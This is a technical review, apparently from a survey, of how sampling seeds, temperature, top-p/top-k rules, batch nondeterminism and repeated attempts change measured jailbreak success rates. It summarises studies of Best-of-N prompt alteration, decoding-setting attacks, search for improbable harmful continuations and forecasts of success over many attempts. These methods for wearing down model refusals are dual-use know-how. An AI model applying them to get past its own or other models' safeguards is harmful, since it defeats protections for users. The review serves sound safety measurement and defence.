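The seed determines the random numbers used in sampling, so changing it can change the response even when all other settings stay the same. Larsen's 20 responses per request came from five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, the label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed between seeds for 12.6% of requests on Gemma 3 12B, the most stable model, and for 23.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable. For these requests, the result of a test that samples only one response depends partly on chance.

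Many of the label changes are mild. Across all seeds and temperatures, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. A benchmark with a yes-or-no judge would therefore record fewer changes, and how many depends on how the judge classifies partial compliance.

Larsen also measured how often a single response gets the same label as the majority of five responses at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B the agreement was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, and Larsen concludes that one response is enough for a greedy test. That conclusion holds for repeating the test but not for predicting what the model does when it samples, because the 98.7% compares greedy responses with other greedy responses.

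The seed results don't establish that greedy decoding understates harm, because labels can change in either direction between refusal and compliance. The rate of full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that responses may have become less coherent at that temperature.

### Findings that survive a change of decoding

Some conclusions hold whether the responses are greedy or sampled. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal signals that a request is harmful also predict which jailbreaks will succeed. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates, collected one greedy response to each from Llama 3.1 8B, and got 27 successes. The successful prompts tended to have lower harmfulness scores than the failed ones. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success has the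 higher score only 22% of the time, compared with 50% for a score unrelated to success.

To check whether the inverse relationship between score and success depended on greedy decoding, they sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 1.0. The success rate was 25.2% when any harmful response counted as a success and 20.2% when the majority of the five decided. Taken separately, the five draws gave rates between 17.5% and 25.7%. The relationship held in every version, so one greedy response per prompt was enough to detect it.

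A second finding, that jailbreak success seemed to depend heavily on the target model, held up less well. Luo and colleagues had compared one greedy response each from Llama, Mistral and Qwen on the same 100 jailbreak prompts, and the three outcomes were not all the same on 64% of the prompts. They then took the 15 sampled responses to each prompt, five per model, shuffled them among the three models and drew one for each. The outcomes still differed on 54% of prompts on average. They concluded that sampling noise alone would produce about 85% of the original disagreement, and stopped quoting the single-response figure.

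The 85% probably overstates the role of chance, because the shuffle includes real differences between models in its estimate of noise. Suppose Mistral always gives a harmful response to some prompt while Llama and Qwen always refuse. Then 5 of the 15 responses are harmful, and three responses drawn from the shuffled pool will differ in outcome with probability 1 − (10 + 120) / 455, or 71%. There are 10 ways to draw three harmful responses, 120 ways to draw three harmless ones, and 455 ways to draw any three. By the reasoning behind the 85%, one would attribute 71% of the difference between these models to noise, even though none of it is random.

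The shuffle is more useful as a test of whether the models differ at all. With one response per model, the models disagreed only 10 percentage points more often than they did after shuffling. When Luo and colleagues instead checked whether any of a model's five responses was harmful, the models disagreed on 81% of prompts, compared with 29% after shuffling. Using five responses made a real difference between the models much easier to see, but comparing any-of-5 rates doesn't show which model is riskier in a single exchange.

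### Why temperature 0 is not always repeatable

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but the same prompt can still produce different text on different runs. In Larsen's experiment, five greedy runs gave identical responses for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The cause is how computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real hardware keeps more digits and has the same problem on a smaller scale. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast servers process several requests together in a batch, and that the order of the additions depends on the shape of the batch. The resulting difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but if the two most probable tokens are almost tied, it can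 change which one comes first, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an analysis by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the calculation is often fully repeatable for a given batch. Users, including anyone testing a commercial model at temperature 0, still see variation because the server may batch the same prompt with different requests each time, and they can't control those requests.

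*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that batch size can change a greedy response. In a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, the output when the server processed eight copies together differed from the single-copy output starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the same text as the single copy. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often batch size changes the response.

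Hardware can also change a model's greedy responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes greedy tests under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of up to 9% with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers. Models that write out long chains of reasoning varied more than others, so safety tests of such models may be less repeatable than the older results for chat models suggest.

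The effect on total ASR appears to be small, at least for short responses. Luo and colleagues ran 300 harmful requests twice with greedy decoding, using a different batch size each time, and ASR moved from 20.7% to 21.7%, a net change of three requests. This is at the lower end of the 1 to 3 point change that Chao and colleagues saw when they moved models to a cloud provider. More than three outcomes may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

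Individual verdicts are less stable. In Larsen's greedy runs, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received different labels across the five seeds, depending on the model. Some of this variation came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1.0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and the judge still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, it labelled one of 643 such sets inconsistently. A tester who finds that a label has changed between greedy runs should therefore compare the two responses before attributing the change to the model.

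Testers can remove the variation by rewriting the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affects them. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab did this and obtained 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, but the first version reduced the number of tokens the server could process per second by about 61.5%. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) applies the same kind of fix to safety tests, and it eliminated the changes in safety labels that had seemed to depend on the batch.

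## How temperature and token-selection rules move the rate

A tester who uses sampling instead of greedy decoding must choose a temperature and, usually, a top-k or top-p rule. These settings change p, the probability that one sampled response is harmful, so two tests of the same model can produce different success rates if their settings differ. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature.

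### A choice between refusing and complying

Suppose the first token of a response decides the outcome. One token leads to a refusal, another leads to a harmful answer, and no other token has any probability. If the complying token has probability c at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is

c_τ = c^(1/τ) / (c^(1/τ) + (1 − c)^(1/τ)).

The odds of compliance at temperature τ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/τ. With c = 0.02, the odds are 1 to 49 at temperature 1, about 1 to 260 at 0.7, and about 1 to 13 at 1.5. The table gives the resulting probabilities for this prompt and three others.

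| Compliance at temperature 1 | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 12.1% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 100% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| 95% | 100% | 98.5% | 87.7% | 81.3% |

A higher temperature moves every row towards 50%, and a lower one moves it towards 0% or 100%. The effect on a whole benchmark therefore depends on the mix of prompts. For a weak attack where 90 prompts out of 100 have c = 0.02 and the other 10 have c = 0.95, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lifts the per-response rate from 11.3% to 19.4%. For a strong attack with the proportions reversed, the same change lowers the rate from 85.7% to 74.5%.

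Unlike in this picture, a real model's response can begin with many different tokens, so compliance can pass 50%. In the earlier example with "I", "Sure" and "Here", if only "I" leads to a refusal, compliance rises from 40% at temperature 1 to 53% at temperature 2.

Temperature also affects every later token, and a useful harmful answer needs hundreds of sensible tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the text, only 13% of 200-token answers would stay coherent. A careful judge labels the derailed answers harmless, so the measured rate can rise with temperature at first and then fall.

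### What top-k and top-p do to an unlikely opening

For the prompt with a 2% chance of compliance, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the refusing token, because its probability alone exceeds 0.9. The rate drops from 2% to zero, and no number of attempts would produce a harmful response. Top-k with k = 5 keeps both tokens and leaves the rate at 2%. If the complying token instead had probability 0.95, top-p would remove the refusal and raise the rate to 100%. With two tokens, top-p at this setting gives the same result as greedy decoding when either token has a probability of at least 0.9, and the same result as plain sampling otherwise.

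If the software applies temperature before top-p, raising the temperature can change which tokens top-p keeps. At temperature 1.5, the complying token has a 7.0% share, and top-p still removes it. At about 1.77, the refusing token's share falls below 90%, so top-p keeps both tokens and the success rate jumps from zero to about 10%. Someone who tested temperatures only up to 1.5 would conclude that temperature has no effect on this prompt.

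This matters for deployed models because many come with a top-p rule. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists the default settings of the open models it tested. The last column below, calculated from those settings, gives the probability that a complying token must exceed at temperature 1 to remain available under the model's defaults, assuming a two-way choice in which refusal is more likely.

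| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Compliance needed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.9 | none | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 27% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 0.9 | 0.6 | none | 41% |

For a prompt with c = 0.2, a test of Llama 3.1 at temperature 1 without top-p would measure a rate of 20%. The rate would be zero under the model's default settings, as it would under greedy decoding. Sampling is therefore more realistic than greedy decoding only if the tester samples with the deployed settings.

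An open model's default decoding settings can depend on the software that runs it. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has a default temperature of 0.8, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared with 1.0 in the Hugging Face library.

### Why temperature tests disagree

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), one of the first systematic studies of jailbreaks, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 at temperature 0 to reduce noise. It then repeated the test at temperature 1 and found that the best attacks remained effective. This result provides little evidence about weak attacks, whose success rates have more room to rise.

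In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that temperature had a large effect on one weak attack. They tested Llama-2-7B on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the response the highest score on a ten-point scale. The ASR of LAA, an attack that uses the model's token probabilities to refine a prompt, rose from 2% (one request) at temperature 0 to 20% (ten requests) at temperature 1. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is about 11% to 33%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Park and colleagues conclude that LAA partly relies on random decoding, and they note that its inventors reported results at temperature 1.

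The success rate of a second attack, PAIR, stayed between 0% and 18% in the same experiment, which Park and colleagues considered too low for firm conclusions about temperature.

They mainly studied the system prompt, comparing the model's ordinary setup with five system prompts that each give the model a personality, such as conscientious or anxious. Under greedy decoding, LAA's ASR ranged from 2% to 58% across the six conditions, and the gaps narrowed as the temperature rose. For a third attack, AutoDAN, the six rates were between 16% and 18% under greedy decoding and spread apart at higher temperatures.

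The two-way choice between complying and refusing could account for both patterns, because greedy decoding always takes the more likely option. A system prompt that raises compliance from 45% to 55% moves the greedy result from 0% to 100%, but moves the sampled rate by only 10 points. One that raises compliance from 5% to 30% leaves the greedy result at 0% and moves the sampled rate by 25 points. Greedy decoding therefore exaggerates changes that cross 50% and hides those that don't. If this explains the patterns, LAA left many requests near 50% and AutoDAN left few. Park and colleagues suggest instead that AutoDAN's wording tightly constrains the greedy response and that randomness loosens this constraint. Their experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

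Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, found that temperature had only a marginal effect on ASR. They studied models that reason about safety before answering, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6 for three attacks. One attack's ASR held steady, another's fell slightly, and the third's varied within a narrow range. They conclude that the weaknesses they found don't depend on random decoding.

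All three attacks were already strong under greedy decoding. On the smaller gpt-oss model and the StrongREJECT requests, their ASRs were 91% for the steady attack, 86% for the drifting one and 62% for the fluctuating one. An attack that starts at 91% cannot rise much, and the arithmetic predicts a slight fall. LAA started at 2%, so it could rise a lot but barely fall. The two experiments are therefore compatible, although they also differ in models and judges, so the attacks' starting strength may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the explanation, a flat result for one attack does not justify ignoring temperature for another.

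### How many refusals survive at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) directly measured how temperature affects refusals. They sent 2,650 prompts without jailbreaks to seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and noted which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with a cap of 128 tokens. Three classifiers decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal.

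At temperature 2, the models still refused in 91.9% of cases on average. Across combinations of model and prompt set, the refusal rate ranged from 84.0% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 97.9% (Gemma 4 12B).

These figures describe lost refusals, not harmful answers, and the difference is important for three reasons:

- Howard and colleagues didn't count incoherent responses as refusals, so part of the loss is nonsense.
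- About half of the 2,650 prompts were ones that a model should answer, and the models wrongly refused some of them. Losing one of those refusals is an improvement.
- The measure starts from prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling can only lower the figure. A prompt with a harmful greedy response might get a refusal at high temperature, but the measure leaves such prompts out.

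A second measure excludes nonsense by counting only coherent responses that don't refuse. At temperature 1, 3% to 17% of the prompts a model had refused got at least one such response in ten attempts, depending on the model. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%, and the share rose for all seven models. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest relative increase, from 3.2% to 15.6%. This is good evidence that high temperatures weaken refusals on prompts where refusal is the most likely outcome, as expected from the two-way choice.

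However, a model often still refuses when sampling changes the first few tokens of its response. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". When it answered the refused requests again at temperature 2, 43% of its responses departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About 93% of all the temperature-2 responses were still refusals, so most of those that departed from the greedy opening were refusals with different wording.

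Sampling also made little difference for prompts whose greedy responses were neither refusals nor harmful. When Howard and colleagues sampled these prompts at temperature 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the responses were harmful, depending on the model.

The top-p or top-k rule greatly affected one model. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama 3.1 produced incoherent text in 70.5% of responses at temperature 1.5 and in 99.97% at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues therefore replaced top-p with a stricter rule that adapts its cutoff to the model's probabilities at each step. If they had kept the default and used a careful judge, Llama would have appeared almost perfectly safe at temperature 2. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would probably have counted much of the nonsense as harmful.

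### Searching for harmful responses

Lin and colleagues report a much larger effect of the token-selection rule. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found harmful responses for over 90% of 128 requests under top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20, compared with 24% under the model's default settings. They did not get these figures by sampling alone, so the figures are not success rates in the sense used so far.

Their program looks for any harmful response that is not too improbable. It first samples ten responses. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations, giving priority to branches that a judge scores as promising, for up to ten minutes per request. In the early part of a response it deliberately tries unlikely tokens, because the likely ones usually lead to refusals. A request counts as a success if the program finds one harmful text whose probability exceeds the threshold

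τ(n) = ε × L_n.

Here n is the length of the text, L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of a typical response, and τ(n) is a probability, not a temperature. In most of the experiments, ε is 0.0001.

Top-k helps the search because it keeps k tokens at every step, however improbable they are. Suppose the first token of a complying answer has probability 0.0001. Top-p removes it, but top-k with k = 5 keeps it if it is among the five most likely tokens. The search could then find a harmful answer and count the request as a success, even though only about one in 10,000 sampled responses would start with that token.

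Lin and colleagues say ε = 0.0001 corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the threshold compares the probability of one exact text with that of a typical text, and a typical text of 200 tokens is itself extremely improbable. How often harmful responses appear depends on how many such texts exist, which the search doesn't count. The threshold also varies with the decoding rule, because L_n does. It is probably lower under top-k, which spreads probability over more texts, so a looser threshold may explain part of the gap between the two rules.

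Repeated sampling gives a better estimate than the search of how often the model produces harmful responses. With Llama's default settings and the same number of generated tokens as the search, sampling found a harmful response for 11.7% of requests, about half as many as the search. Lowering ε to 10^−8 raised the search's rate from 24% to 31%, which confirms that some of the harmful texts are very improbable.

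The search still provides useful information about a model's safeguards, because it doesn't always produce a high success rate under top-k. With k = 5, the same search succeeded for only 2.3% of requests on a model with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains the model to stay safe when researchers disturb its internal calculations.

For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed on Llama under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative that Lin and colleagues tried. They take this as support for a hypothesis from Huang and colleagues (2023) that safety training may fit a model too closely to its default decoding settings. Top-p offers a simpler explanation. If the default settings remove every complying token with a probability below about 21%, many requests will look safe only under those settings, even if training did not fit the model to them.

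Time limits are another possible cause. Under the default settings, 69.5% of the searches on Llama 3.1 8B ran out of time, and only about 6% finished without finding anything. Most of the failures are therefore inconclusive.

### The worst result over many settings

Huang and colleagues turned the choice of decoding settings into an attack called Generation Exploitation. It drew attention to a gap in safety tests, which had mostly used one setting. But its success rate measures something different from the rate at the deployed setting.

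Let p_i(s) be the probability that prompt i gets a harmful response under setting s. At least four rates then answer different questions:

- The **deployed-setting rate** is the average of p_i(s) over prompts at the setting that users actually get.
- The **worst-setting rate** is the highest such average at any one setting.
- The **worst setting for each prompt** gives the average of the highest p_i(s) for every prompt, so different prompts can use different settings.
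- The **any-setting rate** is the share of prompts that succeed at least once when the tester tries every setting.

Suppose there are two decoding settings. For half of the prompts, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 under the first setting and 0.1 under the second. For the other half, these probabilities are reversed. Each setting has an average success rate of 20%, so the deployed-setting rate and the worst-setting rate are both 20%. Choosing the worst setting for each prompt gives 30%. Trying each prompt once under each setting and counting a success if either attempt works gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%.

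The any-setting rate can be high even if the settings make no difference, because every extra setting is also an extra attempt. To show that a setting is more dangerous than the default, a tester has to compare the two at an equal number of attempts.

Reporting only the highest success rate measured across several settings also tends to overstate the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% under each of 20 settings, and a tester samples one response to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The 20 estimates will scatter around 10%, and the highest will average about 16%. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the worst setting from one batch of responses and measuring its rate on a fresh batch.

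Later results suggest that the attack is less effective on newer models. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 50 settings per request and counted a request as a success if any setting worked. They compared this rate with the rate for the same requests sent without an attack.

| Model | Without an attack | Any of 50 settings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 95% | 43 |
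| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 72% | 41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 50% | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 44% | 5 |

The differences also include the effect of the extra attempts, so they probably overstate the effect of the settings. Even so, 50 attempts added only 5 points on Llama 3.1, whereas Lin and colleagues found harmful responses from the same model to over 90% of requests under top-k. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but the contrast suggests that many of the responses found in Lin and colleagues' search are too rare for an ordinary user to encounter.

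### When users can choose the settings

The worst-setting rate matters when users control decoding. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose any temperature and token-selection rule, so the rate measured at the developer's defaults may understate what they can obtain. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so even the worst-setting rate is a lower bound on the risk.

A typical consumer chat service doesn't let users change these settings, so the deployed-setting rate applies. Its users can't obtain a harmful response that appears only at temperature 2. Chu and colleagues therefore classify Generation Exploitation as unavailable to an attacker who can only send prompts. Providers of programming interfaces often let developers adjust the temperature or top-p within limits, and the relevant figure is then the worst-setting rate within the permitted range.

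Providers can also weaken the link between temperature and refusals. Howard and colleagues propose a system that starts a greedy response to every prompt and checks whether it opens like a refusal. If so, the user receives the greedy response. Otherwise the system discards it and samples a new one at the requested temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts the model didn't refuse.

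The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. A greedy test would predict refusals well at any temperature for a service that works this way. It would be less informative about prompts the model doesn't refuse, because users would still get sampled answers to them.

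## How success grows with repeated attempts

Once a tester has chosen the decoding settings, each prompt has a fixed probability p of success per attempt, and the any-of-k rate depends on how p varies across the benchmark, not just on its average. If all 100 prompts have p = 1%, the rate climbs from 1% with one attempt to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, with 100 attempts. If one prompt has p = 1 and the other 99 have p = 0, the rate stays at 1% for any number of attempts. The per-response rate is 1% in both cases, so a tester who knew only that rate, even exactly, couldn't distinguish the two benchmarks.

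### Measuring the any-of-k rate

Estimating p, the chance that one attempt at a prompt succeeds, as the fraction of sampled responses that are harmful and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives, on average, too low a success rate for k attempts. If the true p is 0.1, the correct rate for five attempts is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, but a tester who repeatedly sampled ten responses and applied the formula each time would get an average estimate of only 35%. Because the formula is curved, one harmful response too few in a sample lowers the estimate by more than one too many raises it.

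The formula that counts groups of responses, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), has no such bias. Mark Chen and colleagues proposed it for tests of code generation in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With ten responses, one of them harmful (n = 10, c = 1), and k = 5, 126 of the 252 groups of five leave out the harmful response, so the estimate is 50%. The estimator is right on average because each group is a fair sample of five attempts, but it can still be far off for a single prompt. When p is 0.1, all ten responses are harmless 35% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Averaging over many prompts reduces these errors.

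Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator works only if n is at least k. A tester with ten responses per prompt therefore cannot use it to estimate success over 100 attempts. The simpler formula can be computed for k = 100, but it assumes that a prompt with no harmful response so far will never produce one. A prompt with p = 5% has a 60% chance of producing no harmful response in ten attempts, but a more than 99% chance of producing at least one in 100. To estimate success over more attempts than the number of responses collected, a tester has to assume something about how p varies across prompts.

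### Why growth slows down

Researchers often assume that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its average is a / (a + b), and its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). When a is small, many prompts have a p close to zero.

Call a prompt unbroken if none of its attempts so far has succeeded. A prompt is still unbroken after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying this by the Beta density only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the average over all prompts has an exact form:

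unbroken share = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first factor doesn't depend on k. The second is close to k^(−a) when k is large, so the unbroken share falls roughly as k^(−a). For a = 1 the exact formula simplifies to b / (b + k).

An informal argument gives the same result. After k attempts, almost all prompts with p well above 1/k have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/k have not. The share of prompts still unbroken is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/k, which for a Beta distribution is roughly proportional to (1/k)^a.

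The table compares four benchmarks with the same per-response rate.

| Spread of p across prompts | One attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 100% for one prompt in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The success rate grows more slowly when prompts differ more in how easy they are to break. With a = 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken prompts by only about a fifth.

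Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this slow decline occurs whenever the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), even if the distribution isn't exactly Beta. Under mild conditions, a decline as k^(−a) also implies a density of that shape. They checked the explanation on data from 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance of remaining unbroken fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected from (1 − p)^k. The average over requests fell much more slowly for most models, because a minority of requests had a very small p. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke every request within the available attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average decline.

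### Resampling one prompt and trying altered prompts

The data came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), who tested that year's leading models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes small random changes to the text of a request, sends each altered version once, and stops at the first harmful answer. They used a temperature of 1 and checked by hand every response their judge flagged.

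With up to 10,000 altered versions per request, ASR was 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending the unaltered request once succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the gain on the Claude and GPT models came from the first 100 versions, which raised ASR to 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to 50% on GPT-4o, where they cost about $9 in total. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are of historical interest, but they showed that a model can have a near-zero success rate on one attempt and still have a high any-of-k rate.

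In these results, both the prompt and the randomly sampled response change with each attempt. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent the unchanged request 500 times at temperature 1 to one model from each of three developers. With 500 altered versions, the success rates were 24%, 56% and 68%. These were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for the unchanged request, which implies that resampling alone reached roughly 7%, 3% and 19%. At temperature 0, repeating the unchanged request raised the success rate very little.

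Altered prompts remained effective at temperature 0, where the attack success rate (ASR) on text models was between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Greedy decoding therefore protects a deployed model from someone who resends the same prompt, but much less from someone who keeps changing it.

The arithmetic explains part of the advantage. Suppose half of the altered versions of a request have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. Ten attempts with a new version each time succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Ten responses to one randomly chosen version succeed with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%, because half of the time the attacker has picked a version that never works. For N versions with M responses to each, the chance of complete failure is

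[average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N.

For a fixed total of N × M attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is lowest when each attempt uses a new version. But variety may not be the only reason for the gap Hughes and colleagues measured. The altered versions may also have had a higher average p than the original request, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

An attacker who finds one successful prompt in thousands of attempts can't rely on it to work again. Hughes and colleagues took altered text prompts that had worked once and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the share of harmful responses ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, the range was 15% to 52%, and most prompts worked either nearly always or nearly never.

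An altered prompt that has succeeded once tends to have a higher success rate, p, than a typical altered prompt, because prompts with a high p are more likely to succeed. If p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution across altered prompts, the average is 1%, but a prompt that worked on its first try has an expected p of (0.1 + 1) / (10 + 1), or 10%. Researchers should therefore sample new responses to a published jailbreak found this way before reporting how often it works.

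### Predicting the result of more attempts

Sampling 1,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so several researchers have tried to predict success rates after many attempts from smaller samples. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to −log(ASR), which is close to the share of requests not yet jailbroken when ASR is near 100%. Using the first 1,000 altered text prompts, they predicted ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

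Kazdan and colleagues criticise fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. The rates at different values of k come from the same responses, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line may also follow a trend that does not continue at larger k. For example, if the unbroken share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1, it is 95% after one attempt and 13% after ten. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.24% after 1,000 attempts, but the true value is 2.6%, because the second term starts small and declines very slowly. The forecast in this example overstates ASR, whereas the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues tended to understate it.

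Kazdan and colleagues instead choose the Beta distribution that makes the observed counts of harmful responses most probable. This method accounts for the noise in each count and allows different numbers of attempts per prompt. They suggest making more attempts on the prompts that have succeeded least often, since those determine the rate at large k.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fits the distribution in the same way and then starts from the rate that the tester has measured at n attempts. Its preferred estimator, called SABER, is

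unbroken share at k = unbroken share at n × (n/k)^a.

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a = 0.3, the formula predicts that 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, will still be unbroken after 1,000. A smaller a implies slower growth in risk, although one passage in the paper associates a small a with rapid growth.

SABER was tested on 159 HarmBench requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. For altered text prompts against GPT-4.1 mini, SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple formula 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%. A Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and the fitted values of a ranged from 0.15 to 1.44.

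In the same data, the ranking of attacks depends on k. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that uses a trained model to write suffixes had a higher success rate in a single attempt than random text changes. By 15 attempts the text changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the suffix attack. The formula predicts this reversal, since the fitted value of a was 0.16 for the suffix attack and 0.37 for the text changes.

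### Where the forecasts break down

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, questions whether a fixed exponent exists at all. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier of random height. For an altered version of a request at temperature T,

p = exp(−α − η/T), with a maximum of 1.

Here α is the request's basic resistance, and η is an extra barrier that varies randomly between its altered versions. Five numbers describe how α and the typical size of η vary across requests. In this model, the logarithm of a request's average p roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent a should slowly increase as attempts accumulate.

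Biroli tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 AdvBench requests and up to 10,000 altered versions of each. On the smaller model, the measured exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two versions to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off.

The trap model, fitted to results from at most 100 versions per request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models. A Beta fit in the style of SABER was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. This difference can be small in practice, since the two forecasts for the smaller model separated only when fewer than one request in 1,000 should have remained unbroken, which puts ASR above 99.9% under either. SABER's good results in its own test don't conflict with Biroli's,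 because that test extended the data tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

The fitted values for the two Qwen models give a realistic example of the contrast between equal and unequal prompts. They imply that a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time on either model. With 100 altered versions of each request, they imply that at least one version succeeds for about 97% of requests on the smaller model and 63% on the larger, where requests differ much more in difficulty. Biroli tuned the strength of the alterations separately for each model, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two, but it shows that models with the same single-attempt rate can have very different success rates over 100 attempts.

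The size of the benchmark is a second problem for forecasts. Once every request on a finite list has succeeded except the most resistant one, the measured curve follows that request's exponential decline. On the smaller Qwen model this began after roughly 100 versions, and the measured exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100. In Biroli's results, smaller random subsets of the requests reached this change sooner, which suggests that it comes from the list. Other researchers had treated such a change as a property of the model. A tester who measures only the end of the curve could conclude that all resistance collapses, when a longer list would have contained harder requests.

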